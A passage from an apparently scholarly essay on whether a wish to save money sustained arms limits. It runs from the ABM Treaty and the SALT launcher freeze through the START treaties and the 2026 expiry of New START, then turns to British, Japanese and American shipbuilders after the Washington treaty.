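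The technical explanation has somewhat better support. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reproduces a CIA memorandum of August 1970 on the Moscow defences. The Soviet Union had scaled back its plans for them considerably, and CIA analysts thought this was probably because it had realised an attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors. A defence that does not work is also a waste of money, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Moscow's third reason to sign was to stop the Americans from building a defence that might one day make Soviet missiles less effective. All of this is inference by American officials and analysts, so any figure for the Soviet saving would be a guess. McNamara had estimated that a nationwide Soviet system would cost $20 billion to $25 billion, but he did not know whether Moscow meant to build one.

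### What the ABM Treaty saved

The treaty allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. It banned any defence of the whole country and any interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2 on 3 August 1972, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*.

Nixon thought he gave up nothing by signing the treaty. In a conversation taped at the White House in June 1972, he reminded his secretary of state that Safeguard had passed by one vote and that another site would have no chance in Congress. The State Department's Office of the Historian published the transcript as *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*. Nixon had said the same to sceptical Republican senators whose votes he needed, so he had a reason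 to make the treaty sound painless. But he repeated it in private to two colleagues who knew the facts, which makes it more credible.

The claim was still too strong. In August 1970 the Senate had voted 52 to 47 against removing $322.2 million for further sites (Voteview, *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483*). Work had begun on the Montana site, and the treaty stopped it. The government's *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) proposed using components from Montana for a site at Washington, which would then cost only about $100 million more than finishing Montana. Congress never paid for the Washington site. So the cap prevented the Montana site, may have prevented one or two others that Congress had started to prepare, and probably made no difference to the rest of the twelve.

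Spinardi estimates that the United States spent more than $30 billion on Safeguard in 2010 prices. The original plan would have cost about $60 billion in the same prices, so the country avoided roughly half the cost, or about $5 billion in prices of the time. This is an upper limit on what the treaty saved, because Congress would probably have refused some of the sites anyway. The two figures also may not cover the same items.

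By 1974 neither country had started a second site, and in July they signed a protocol that cut the allowance to one each. The lower cap did not require either side to stop building anything. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow and the United States kept Grand Forks in North Dakota. The US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, had already told Congress that Grand Forks would run at full capacity for just one year. The army declared the site operational around the end of September 1975. On 2 October the House of Representatives voted to close it, the Senate agreed in November, and the army shut it down in February 1976, keeping one radar in use.

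The treaty contributed to this further saving. While Safeguard could still grow, its supporters could defend Grand Forks as the first part of a larger system. Under the cap, it could only ever be one site that a Soviet attack would overwhelm, and even committed supporters found the expense hard to justify. Opponents had feared in 1969 that nobody would be able to stop the programme once funding began, but they were wrong.

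### The freeze on launchers

The Interim Agreement limited each country to the long-range missile launchers it already had or was building. The United States could have 1,054 on land and up to 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union about 1,600 on land and up to 950 on submarines. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on a missile, and it ran from 1972 to 1977, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office.

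The United States had stopped adding launchers before it signed the freeze. On the June 1972 tape Nixon said that the country had no programme for new land-based missiles and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff flatly opposed a crash programme for submarines. Matching the Soviet numbers would have needed a $20 billion increase in the defence budget, which he called "totally unrealistic". Conservatives who talked of regaining superiority backed away when they considered the cost and the technology, according to Time's *The Detente Dilemma*. A shortage of money thus explains why the United States had stopped adding launchers, but the freeze itself did not constrain it.

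The freeze may have been tighter for the Soviet Union, which had been digging new silos for years. But the Soviet Union had about 50 per cent more land-based launchers than the United States when the freeze began, and it went on to replace its older missiles with better ones, which the agreement largely allowed.

In June 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, said he could not back the agreements unless Congress paid for new offensive weapons, including the Trident missile submarine and the B-1 bomber. That summer he also asked for money to begin a long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless jet with a nuclear warhead. Nixon disliked Laird's threat because it might start a fight with senators who opposed the new weapons, but he wanted the weapons too. The agreements therefore helped make the case to Congress for new spending, much as the London treaty's unfilled ceilings had helped the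 American navy in the 1930s.

The freeze did not stop warhead numbers from rising. In 1966 McNamara had projected that ten years later the United States would have 1,683 missiles carrying 6,931 warheads, about four to each missile. After the freeze, the Americans went on replacing single-warhead missiles with the three-warhead Minuteman III, and the navy's new Poseidon missile carried about ten. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs of its own in the mid-1970s.

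The Pentagon's budget for strategic forces, which excluded most research, was roughly $7 billion to $8 billion a year both before and after 1972. Prices rose by nearly half between 1970 and 1976, so the same sum bought much less. But this decline in real spending had begun in the 1960s, once the government had paid for its main missile forces, and the 1972 agreement made no obvious difference to it. Kissinger had told Congress that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to build more offensive weapons. The ABM Treaty may have removed a reason to add still more warheads, but both countries deployed MIRVs in large numbers anyway.

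When the five-year freeze expired in October 1977, both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a replacement. Neither had much reason to break it, because it let them add as many warheads as they wanted. Limits on warheads came later, when the Soviet Union was much shorter of money.

### Large budgets and the Strategic Defense Initiative

The ABM Treaty survived the rise in military spending in the 1980s, which suggests that it did not rest only on the wish to save money. Congress increased defence budgets by about half, after inflation, between 1980 and 1985. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless, and the United States spent about $30 billion on research under his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) over the next decade.

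Reagan's lawyers tried to loosen the treaty rather than leave it, arguing that it allowed the government to develop and test defences based on new technologies such as space-based lasers. Their reading became official policy. Americans who had negotiated the treaty objected strongly, and in 1987 Congress withheld money for tests that the traditional reading forbade. Bill Clinton's government returned to the traditional reading in 1993, as Burr relates.

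The relative cost of offence and defence was one reason that Reagan did not deploy a missile defence. In 1985 his adviser Paul Nitze, who had supported Safeguard, proposed that the United States deploy a defence only if adding to it cost less than the Soviet Union would have to spend to overcome the addition. Reagan adopted this test, which made the cost comparison in McNamara's table a condition for deployment. SDI did not pass it. More money could pay for more research, but it could not change the cost ratio while the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and could build more.

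Moscow also wanted to keep the treaty. The former Soviet negotiator Nazarkin (2021) recalls that Moscow offered to cut its offensive weapons if both sides promised not to withdraw for 15 to 20 years. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986 it asked for only ten. The Americans accepted ten years on condition that both countries eliminate all their ballistic missiles within that time. The Soviet Union refused, because it had no air bases near the United States and would have been at a disadvantage if only bombers remained. By then the treaty had a use that nobody had stressed in the budget debates of 1969. It limited missile defences, and Moscow would not reduce its missiles unless it knew that the rest could get through.

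### The American withdrawal

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which ended on 13 June 2002. He said the treaty kept the United States from protecting itself against missile attacks by terrorists or hostile smaller states. His government named Iraq and North Korea as future threats and called the treaty a relic of the Cold War. It planned to put interceptors at Fort Greely in Alaska, where the treaty did not allow a site, and to use radars in tests that Pentagon lawyers admitted would break the treaty's rules. Unlike Reagan, Bush did not claim his plans complied with the treaty.

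A defence that Russia could overwhelm might still stop North Korea, because a state with a handful of missiles cannot easily add hundreds more. McNamara had recognised this in 1966, when he estimated that a light system costing about $4 billion could cut American deaths in an attack by 75 Chinese missiles from ten million to one million. He thought a far larger defence against the Soviet Union would be pointless. In 2001, however, the threat was still mostly a forecast. North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998 but had no missile that could reliably reach American cities.

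Better technology is a weaker explanation. By 2001 interceptors could destroy a warhead by hitting it, without a nuclear explosion, which removed one of the objections to Sentinel. But several tests had failed, and engineers still disputed whether interceptors could tell warheads from decoys. Spinardi accepts that the technology had improved significantly but thinks missile defence came to look feasible mainly because the expected attack had become smaller.

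The federal budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001, but the dates do not suggest that spare money ended the treaty. The surplus was largest in 2000, when Clinton postponed the decision on whether to deploy missile defences. Bush gave notice of withdrawal after a recession had begun, when the surplus was disappearing. The attacks of 11 September 2001 probably mattered more, because they made Congress reluctant to refuse money for anything meant to protect the country.

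Russia's weakness made it safer for the United States to leave the treaty. In 1972 the United States had to expect the Soviet Union to answer new defences with more missiles. In 2001 Russia had a much smaller economy and could not afford an arms race. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russian security. A month before the treaty lapsed, the two governments signed an agreement to reduce their warheads. In the two-state model, the prospect of an arms race should have deterred the United States from leaving, but a race had become unlikely. However, Russia had also been weak throughout the 1990s, when Clinton kept the United States in the treaty.

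The party in power changed in 2001. Republican governments had wanted to loosen or end the treaty since the 1980s, while Clinton's had defended it. The small new threats gave Bush his reason for leaving, and Russia's weakness meant he risked little by doing so, but the timing was probably due to his victory in the 2000 election. As in Tokyo in 1934, the officials who valued the limit no longer controlled the decision.

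### Does a cap on a poor weapon last longer?

The ABM Treaty lasted more than twice as long as the Washington limits on capital ships. The simplest explanation is that a defence against thousands of Soviet warheads was a bad purchase even for a rich government. Garwin (1973) argued in *Future Forces and Future Policies* that trying to defend the population was "not simply wasteful but counterproductive". His argument did not depend on a shortage of money, and it remained valid when defence budgets grew. Japan's admirals, by contrast, had thought more battleships were well worth having.

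A cap of this kind may save little, however. The United States had no missile defence of its territory between 1976 and 2004, although the treaty allowed it a hundred interceptors, so for most of the treaty's life the limit on numbers did not hold it back. The treaty still restrained the testing and basing of new systems, and it reassured each side that the other would not attempt a national defence. Those effects had some value, since governments do buy poor defences when they are frightened or when a rival seems to be ahead, as Johnson did in 1967. The money saved depends on how often governments would have done this without the treaty, which nobody can measure.

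Events since 2002 suggest that the treaty's limit on the number of interceptors was not preventing a large programme. By 2017 the United States had installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the treaty had allowed at a single site. It had left the treaty because it wanted to place and test interceptors in ways that the treaty banned. Russia kept its system around Moscow and did not build a nationwide one.

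Whether a weapon is worth buying also depends on which adversary it is meant to counter, and governments can change their minds about that. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a defence against Russian and Chinese missiles as well as those of smaller states, and he put its cost at $175 billion. Russia and China can add warheads, as the Soviet Union could in 1966, and no treaty now limits the American system.

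## Soviet and Russian shortage of money and the strategic ceilings of 1987 to 2026

The launcher freeze of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union add as many warheads as they wanted. They agreed to reduce their nuclear weapons only after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, when the Soviet economy was in trouble. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, capped long-range weapons. The last of the treaties that followed, New START, ended on 5 February 2026. The limits Gorbachev agreed to look like the clearest example since those of Argentina and Chile in 1902 of limiting arms because a country was running out of money, but scholars disagree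 about how much the money mattered to him.

### The size of the Soviet burden

Soviet growth slowed steadily after 1960 and dropped sharply in the mid-1970s. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that this decline drove the change in Soviet foreign policy. By their figures, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one in the decade before Gorbachev took office. Before the First World War, Germany outgrew Britain by 0.8 points a year, which was enough to alarm British politicians. The Soviet Union was also much further behind to begin with. Its output peaked relative to America's in 1970, at 57 per cent, according to a CIA estimate that many economists think is too high.

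Brooks and Wohlforth put military spending in the early 1980s at about 40 per cent of the Soviet budget and 15 to 20 per cent of national output, and rising. They call this at least four times the American level. But the United States spent about 5 per cent of its output on defence in 1980, so the Soviet share of output was about four times the American one at the top of their range and about three times at the bottom.

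Estimates of the Soviet defence burden vary because no published budget showed it in full. The government published a defence figure of around 20 billion roubles a year, which left out most weapons and research. In 1989 Gorbachev announced a figure of 77.3 billion, about 8 per cent of output, but this still valued weapons at state-set prices. Those prices were too low because arms factories had first claim on good materials and skilled workers without paying their full worth.

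CIA analysts instead counted Soviet forces, estimated what each item cost and added up the total in roubles, which gave about 15 per cent of Soviet output for 1980. The weak point of this method was pricing. In 1976 the agency had nearly doubled its estimate, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent, after learning that Soviet weapons cost more roubles to make than it had assumed. The forces were no larger than before. The economist Clifford Gaddy avoided prices by measuring the defence sector's share of the workforce, and arrived at 20 per cent. But Soviet arms factories also made televisions and refrigerators, so counting their workers can overstate the military share. If the CIA also overestimated Soviet output, as its critics say, the same spending was a larger share of it.

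Only a small part of the money went on long-range nuclear weapons, and the army and its equipment cost far more. Moscow also paid to keep its allies. The party's Central Committee put foreign aid at 2 per cent of output, and Eastern Europe received Soviet energy and raw materials in exchange for goods that would have sold badly elsewhere. A government looking for savings would therefore have started with the army and the allies. Missile treaties could save money mainly by easing the confrontation that justified the other spending.

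### Gorbachev's reasons

On 4 October 1986, a week before he met Reagan at Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that their goal was to prevent another round of the arms race. If it came, he said, "we will lose it, because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". He had reason to fear this round more than earlier ones, because it would depend on electronics. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made nearly 8.7 million. Some Soviet generals wanted a crash programme like the one that had produced the country's hydrogen bombs and missiles in the 1950s, but the economy had been growing fast then.

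Gorbachev's predecessors had already begun to economise. In 1980 and 1981 the leadership privately ruled out sending troops into Poland, judging that the Soviet Union could not afford it. In 1982 Leonid Brezhnev lectured his military leaders about controlling spending, and he and the next two leaders capped its growth. Brooks and Wohlforth agree that Gorbachev and his advisers had new ideas about security, but argue that those ideas were accepted largely because the economy was declining, and that his critics had no alternative the country could afford.

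Other scholars think the ideas mattered more. English (2000), in *Russia and the Idea of the West*, attributes Gorbachev's foreign policy to an intellectual revolution among liberal academics and policy advisers over the preceding decades. According to the historian David Holloway, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser Anatoli Cherniaev gave the central role to this "new thinking", whose main claim was that neither side could make itself secure by threatening the other. *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (English, 2002) faults Brooks and Wohlforth for favouring material causes to the exclusion of others. English accepted that economic decline was a necessary cause of the reforms but not that it was sufficient, since Soviet leaders might have muddled through or turned more hostile.

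The historian Stephen Kotkin has called the Soviet Union of the early 1980s "lethargically stable". American Affairs quotes him in a review of a book by Vladislav Zubok, who argues that Gorbachev's reforms did more to bring down the state than the problems they were meant to fix. If that is right, the Soviet Union was short of money, but Gorbachev still had a choice, at least for some years.

Evangelista notes in *Explaining the Cold War's end* that few observers deny that economic decline played some part. He concentrates on Gorbachev's December 1988 speech at the United Nations, which announced that the Soviet army would give up 500,000 men without asking for anything in return. He compares this with the large army cuts that Nikita Khrushchev made from the mid-1950s. The Soviet economy was growing quickly then, so a Soviet leader could reduce his forces without being short of money. But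 Khrushchev wanted the men and the money for civilian industry, so his cuts are evidence against shortage as the cause, but not against the wish to save.

The two camps have since moved closer together. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, say that economic decline made retrenchment the most likely response, but not an inevitable one. They also quote English's own finding that economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument with Politburo sceptics such as Yegor Ligachev. Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, emphasises both the leaders and economic and social forces.

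Given English's finding, Gorbachev's remark of October 1986 is better evidence of why the Politburo went along than of what he wanted himself. He made it in private, which makes it better evidence than a public speech, but he was trying to persuade people who cared about Soviet power and might not have cared about his ideals. An arms limit needed the consent of both Gorbachev and the Politburo, and without the economic argument he would have had much more trouble getting the Politburo's consent.

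The terms Gorbachev accepted in the INF Treaty do not look like those of a government trying to save money. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet government had already paid for its missiles, so it saved only their upkeep and had to pay for destroying them. Hard-liners objected that he had given up the Oka, a new missile whose range, by Soviet figures, was below the treaty's minimum. Any large saving came from avoiding a further arms race, and nobody can say how much that was.

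### Russia after the Soviet collapse

START I allowed each country 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. When negotiators compared their forces in 1990, each side had more than 10,000 warheads by the treaty's rules. By the time the treaty took effect, in December 1994, the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia's economy was partway through a contraction of about 40 per cent. The factory that had built Russia's heaviest missiles was in Ukraine. Russia retired old missiles and submarines much faster than it could replace them, so the limit did not constrain it for years before the treaty expired. In July 2009, a few months before expiry, Russia had 3,897 warheads by the treaty's count and the United States had 5,916.

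Russia could not easily afford to dismantle its old weapons either, because the missiles contained toxic fuel and the submarines had reactors that needed to be removed. In 1991 the US Congress adopted a plan by the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to pay for part of the work in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The programme received roughly $400 million a year through most of the 1990s, and by 2013 it had helped to destroy more than 900 long-range land-based missiles and about thirty missile submarines. In 2012 Russia declined to renew the arrangement in its old form, partly because it could by then pay for the work itself.

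A cap can also be too high for a poor country. START II, signed in January 1993, set a ceiling of 3,000 to 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, which carried most of Russia's warheads. To stay level with the United States, Russia would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles that it could not afford. Like Chile in 1914, it was the party with less money and wanted a lower ceiling. Critics in the Russian parliament delayed ratification for years, partly because of the cost of the new missiles, and in 1997 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to seek a later treaty with a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500. START II never took effect, and the later treaty was never signed.

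The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads for 2012. President George W. Bush had announced the same range for American forces six months before he signed it, so the treaty formalized a decision the United States had already made. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with another 100 launchers in reserve. Russia signed even though its finances had recovered and it was replacing its missiles, which suggests that it had reasons for a cap beyond its budget.

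### What the ceilings saved the United States

American spending on long-range nuclear weapons fell steeply in the early 1990s, but the treaties explain little of the fall. In January 1992 President George H. W. Bush capped purchases of the B-2 bomber at 20, when the air force still hoped for 75, and cancelled a new small missile. START I, which was not yet in force, required neither step. The Soviet Union had just broken up, and Congress was unwilling to keep paying.

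The best evidence on what the later ceilings saved is the Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020). New START was due to expire within months, and members of Congress wanted to know what it would cost to build back up to the level of each earlier treaty. For each level, the report estimates the cost of a cheaper method, which puts more warheads on the missiles and bombers the United States already has or plans to buy, and a more expensive one, which buys more missiles, submarines and bombers and loads them as lightly as now. The estimates are in 2020 dollars and exclude the cost of existing plans.

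| Level | Deployed warheads | Method | One-time cost | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow Treaty | 1,700–2,200 | No change of plan | 0 | 0 |
| START II | 3,000 | More warheads per missile | $0.1 billion | 0 |
| START II | 3,000 | More missiles, submarines and bombers | $114–172 billion | $3–8 billion |
| START I | 6,000 | Full loads, plus the fewest new launchers | $88–149 billion | $4–10 billion |
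| START I | 6,000 | Mostly new launchers | $410–439 billion | $24–28 billion |

The first row is zero because the treaties counted warheads differently. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, while under the Moscow Treaty the United States counted all the weapons stored at bomber bases. The American force of 2020 came to 1,467 warheads under New START's rules, 1,962 under the Moscow Treaty's and 3,920 under START I's. The ceiling fell by 75 per cent between START I and New START, but under START I's rules the 2020 force was only about a third below the old ceiling.

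Uploading means adding stored warheads to missiles already in service, so it requires no new missiles, silos or submarines. The American Trident submarine missile can hold eight warheads and carried about four on average. The land-based Minuteman III can hold three and carried one. The Budget Office based its estimate of $100 million on what the Pentagon had reported spending to remove warheads when New START took effect. That would pay for adding about 1,100 warheads, at roughly $90,000 each.

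New launchers are expensive because each is a large machine that needs its own crew and maintenance. A new submarine with its missiles would cost $8.5 billion and carry about 67 warheads at current loadings, or around $127 million a warhead. Ten new silos with eleven missiles would cost $1 billion, or $100 million a deployed warhead if each silo held a single-warhead missile. Deploying a warhead on a new launcher costs more than a thousand times as much as uploading one to an existing launcher. It also takes far longer. Production lines are busy replacing the existing force, so extra submarines and missiles would probably not arrive before the late 2030s.

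The United States had about 3,800 warheads in its stockpile, so uploading could not take it much past the START II level without new ones. New warheads would cost $15 million to $20 million each, or $45 billion to $60 billion for 3,000. The table leaves out this cost, along with the cost of any new bases and factories. Uploading also shortens a missile's range, so submarines would have to patrol closer to their targets. And a silo with three warheads is a more tempting target than a silo with a single warhead, because one hit destroys all three.

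The $439 billion is the cost of returning, by the most expensive method, to a force the United States had given up. It is not an estimate of what New START saved. Those savings depend on what the government would have done without the treaty, which the Budget Office did not try to predict. It acknowledged that the United States might keep its plans unchanged, in which case the treaty saved nothing.

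New START allowed the United States 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it had about 880 before the cuts. To comply, the navy disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 submarines, and the air force took 50 missiles out of their silos and converted about 30 bombers to carry only non-nuclear weapons. But the country had paid for all of these missiles and bombers long before. The air force expected to spend only $20 million on removing and storing the 50 missiles, and it kept the empty silos in working order. So the cap limited the number of weapons ready for use but hardly affected spending.

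The cap also did little to limit the new force the Pentagon was planning. The treaty allowed all of the planned submarines, missiles and bombers, which would cost about $240 billion to produce. Under New START's rules, the force would carry 1,267 warheads, well below the limit of 1,550, though its 783 launchers would be close to the limit of 800. The treaty saved a large sum only if the United States would otherwise have bought many more launchers. A Pentagon assessment that became public in 2012 makes this unlikely. It concluded that Russia could gain no significant military advantage even by cheating on a large scale, mainly because some American submarines are always hidden at sea.

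Governments do not always follow such assessments. The Budget Office thought a large Russian lead in numbers might unsettle America's allies or embolden Moscow, so a president might expand the force without a military reason. Losing New START's inspections could also cost money. The treaty let each side make up to 18 on-site inspections a year and count the warheads on a missile of its choice, which no satellite can do. Without inspections, the United States might want more satellites, and two recent ones for detecting missile launches cost $1.1 billion each. The treaty therefore probably saved little in most years, but it would have saved a lot if it prevented a panic.

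In the two-state model, the wish to save money can sustain a useful cap only when building costs are neither too low nor too high. Uploading, or putting more warheads on existing missiles, seems to cost too little, since a government can respond to a rival's extra warheads for almost nothing. New launchers probably cost too much, since neither country wanted many more than it had planned. If so, the wish to avoid the cost of an arms race did little to protect New START, and each government needed some other reason to keep to the limit, such as the inspections or the small military value of extra warheads.

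### The end of New START

New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in February 2021, just before the treaty would have expired. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped exchanging data but said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

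On 13 February 2025 President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States, Russia and China were all spending money on nuclear weapons that they could put to better use, and that there was no reason to build new ones when the existing stock could destroy the world many times over. Hoover had made a similar complaint about the cost of the navy in 1929. Trump wanted to meet Putin and President Xi Jinping of China and propose that all three countries halve their military budgets. Putin said later that month that halving was a good idea, but China refused to take part.

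On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same and took no steps that upset the balance. He mentioned American plans for missile defences in space. On 5 October Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but Russian officials said they received no formal reply. In January 2026 Trump told the New York Times that if the treaty expired, it expired, and that he would make a better one. On 5 February, the day the treaty expired, he wrote that American experts should work on a new, modernised treaty instead of extending a badly negotiated deal. A few days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

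Russia's offer is consistent with a shortage of money. The war in Ukraine had pushed its military spending to about 7 per cent of output in 2024, and Russia raised its value-added tax to 22 per cent at the start of 2026. Some American analysts cited by the Budget Office believed that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could, so keeping the limits meant giving up a possible early lead. However, the offer committed Russia to little. It did not include inspections, so the United States could not have checked the number of warheads on each Russian missile. It might also have slowed development of the American missile shield.

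American budgets moved in the opposite direction from Trump's remarks of February 2025. In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that the country's nuclear forces would cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, about a quarter more than its previous ten-year estimate. In January 2026 Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, 50% more than the $1 trillion he expected for 2026. In July 2025 Congress had also set aside $62 million to reopen the submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed for New START, but prohibited committing the money before 1 March 2026, about three weeks after the treaty was due to end. If the money covers all 56 tubes, it comes to about $1.1 million each. The delay implies that the treaty's cap was limiting American forces.

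### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met together for the first time on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, China. It was the first discussion of nuclear arms control between leaders since New START ended, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* (Kang, 2026). Trump opened by saying that the three countries were uniquely placed to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use. Xi called for a world without nuclear weapons and proposed a crisis communication channel. Putin spoke mainly about regional conflicts and the three countries' joint responsibility for peace, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

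EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026) cites the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that the leaders agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no limit on weapons. According to Kang, the White House statement repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the points Kang reports from the statement repeated his complaint about the cost. This evidence suggests that saving money played little or no part, though the three men talked for more than an hour and Trump may have raised the cost in private.

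### Why the wish to save did not keep the cap

If Trump meant what he said in 2025, the United States let New START lapse while its president wanted to spend less on the weapons it covered. One reason is that extending the treaty for a year would have saved almost nothing, because the money was going on replacing old submarines, missiles and bombers, and the treaty allowed all of that. A finance ministry therefore had no strong reason to fight for an extension. In 1921, by contrast, an agreement let three governments stop paying for ships that were already being built.

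Trump may also have meant his remark to reporters only briefly. His later budget requests are better evidence of his priorities, and they suggest that he wanted to spend less only if the other countries did too. Harding likewise praised disarmament in public in 1921 while he was ready for an arms race if the talks failed. But Congress wanted to save money then, whereas in 2025 it voted extra money for nuclear weapons.

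China's nuclear buildup is the strongest explanation for the American refusal. China has more than 600 warheads and the United States and Russia more than 5,000 each, according to Kang, but China has been building quickly. In 2023 a bipartisan commission created by Congress warned that the United States would soon face two nuclear rivals of similar strength and should prepare to deploy its stored warheads. A limit shared only with Russia would have restricted that deployment. Argentina had left its treaty with Chile for a similar reason when Brazil began building up its navy.

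Russia and the United States seem to have judged the same cap differently because of both money and China. The United States had more to spend than Russia and, unlike Russia, treated China as an adversary. Both explanations fit the difference, and the public record is not enough to separate them. The timing is some reason to give the Chinese build-up more weight. American officials were asking for a treaty that included China in 2020, five years before Trump spoke of halving budgets, and were reluctant at the time to extend New START without one.

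Any joint limit would have to deal with the difference in size between the three arsenals. If all three countries accepted a ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could go on building for years, and the United States and Russia would save nothing. A ceiling nearer China's present numbers would let the United States and Russia give up many of the weapons they are now paying to replace. China asks for something close to this when it says the two should make substantial cuts before it accepts limits. This is the only one of these arrangements that would save the United States much money.

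## Limits on private industries that were making money

In the arms cases, governments had been paying for the weapons they agreed to limit, so they saved money when they stopped. The private firms that built the weapons lost income. A government may save nothing by limiting products that firms sell to the public, such as those of AI companies and chip makers. Warship builders, whaling companies and makers of ozone-depleting chemicals all lost business under international limits, but not all of them resisted, and those that did were not always successful.

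### Shipyards and armour makers after 1922

In October 1921 the British navy ordered armour for its four new capital ships. John Brown, a steelmaker with works in Sheffield and a shipyard on the Clyde, received orders for one of the ships and 9,700 tons of armour, enough to keep its armour plant busy for two years. The navy suspended the work in November, when the Washington conference opened, and later cancelled it. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930*, a study of company records, reports that another firm, Cammell Laird, proposed a £250,000 modernisation of its armour works that November and dropped it in December. The Glasgow firm Beardmore had £4.2 million of orders by November 1921 but carried out only £11,000 worth. Sheffield had about 40,000 men out of work at the time.

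The government paid the contractors for what they had already done. By 10 April 1922 it had spent £935,218 on the four ships, all but about £60,000 of it on material that the two replacement ships would need anyway, according to Hansard (1922). That December a minister said the government had also compensated contractors for lost profit and overheads in "a few isolated cases", but he would not publish the amounts, citing the public interest (Hansard, 1922). The navy minister later put total spending on the four ships at about £2 million, so the compensation was probably no more than about £1 million.

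The armour makers mainly wanted money to keep idle plant and skilled men together until orders returned. In 1925 the Admiralty paid Vickers and Armstrong £86,000 each, John Brown £49,078 and Cammell Laird £41,365, and the firms promised to stay ready to make a minimum amount of armour. The total, £262,443, was about a quarter of the £1 million a year that Britain saved on upkeep by having two new battleships instead of four. The shell makers Hadfields and Firth made a similar promise in 1922 and in return divided the navy's orders for large armour-piercing shells between them.

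Members of Parliament questioned the expense, and one pointed out that Britain had five armour plants when one could make all it needed until 1931 (Hansard (1926)). The navy minister, William Bridgeman, replied a week later that each maker received a share of the orders at prices that allowed for the high cost of small batches, according to Hansard. In 1927 he insisted that the Admiralty paid only for armour it had ordered (Hansard (1927)). He may have been describing the same payments both times, in which case the subsidy was a high price for the armour. Some warship builders also formed a secret ring to fix prices, so the navy probably paid more for its ships than it realised.

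The payments did not restore the industry. Cammell Laird stopped paying dividends in 1923, and in 1926 John Brown missed one for the first time in fifty years. Vickers and Armstrong merged their arms businesses in 1927, and by the end of 1930 mergers had left Sheffield with three arms makers instead of five. The treaty was one of several causes. Britain had also cancelled many warships at the end of the war, foreign orders had dried up, and the country had more steelworks than it could use. Ageing boards of directors made matters worse by waiting for naval orders to come back.

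In Japan, Mitsubishi and Kawasaki had been building four of the seven large ships on Hughes's list. Within a year of the treaty, the navy had ordered heavy cruisers from both firms, because the treaty did not limit their number. This shift to cruisers reduced the governments' savings but helped the yards, and it probably weakened any wish they had to fight the treaty.

Bethlehem, Newport News and New York Shipbuilding owned the private yards that were building the cancelled American ships. Two of them had several more years of work turning unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which they completed in 1927. Other orders had fallen sharply in 1926. The yards could next hope for a large cruiser programme, but in June 1927 the three main naval powers met in Geneva to limit cruisers.

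### William Shearer and the Geneva conference

In March 1927 officials of the shipbuilding firms hired William Shearer, a publicist who had lobbied for them the year before. The officials had calculated that a limit on cruisers might cost the firms as much as $54 million in orders, according to Fanning. Shearer later said they had paid him $25,000 (Time's *Arson*). The president of New York Shipbuilding told a Senate committee that the three firms had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all, according to the Australian Press Association.

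Either sum was small compared with the stakes. If the yards expected to keep a tenth of $54 million as profit, $25,000 was worth spending even if it raised the chance of failure at Geneva by only half a percentage point. So the payment shows that the firms wanted the conference to fail, but not that they thought Shearer could make it fail. They spent far more, $143,000, to get Congress to pass a 1928 law supporting American merchant shipping, which promised the yards work from a different customer.

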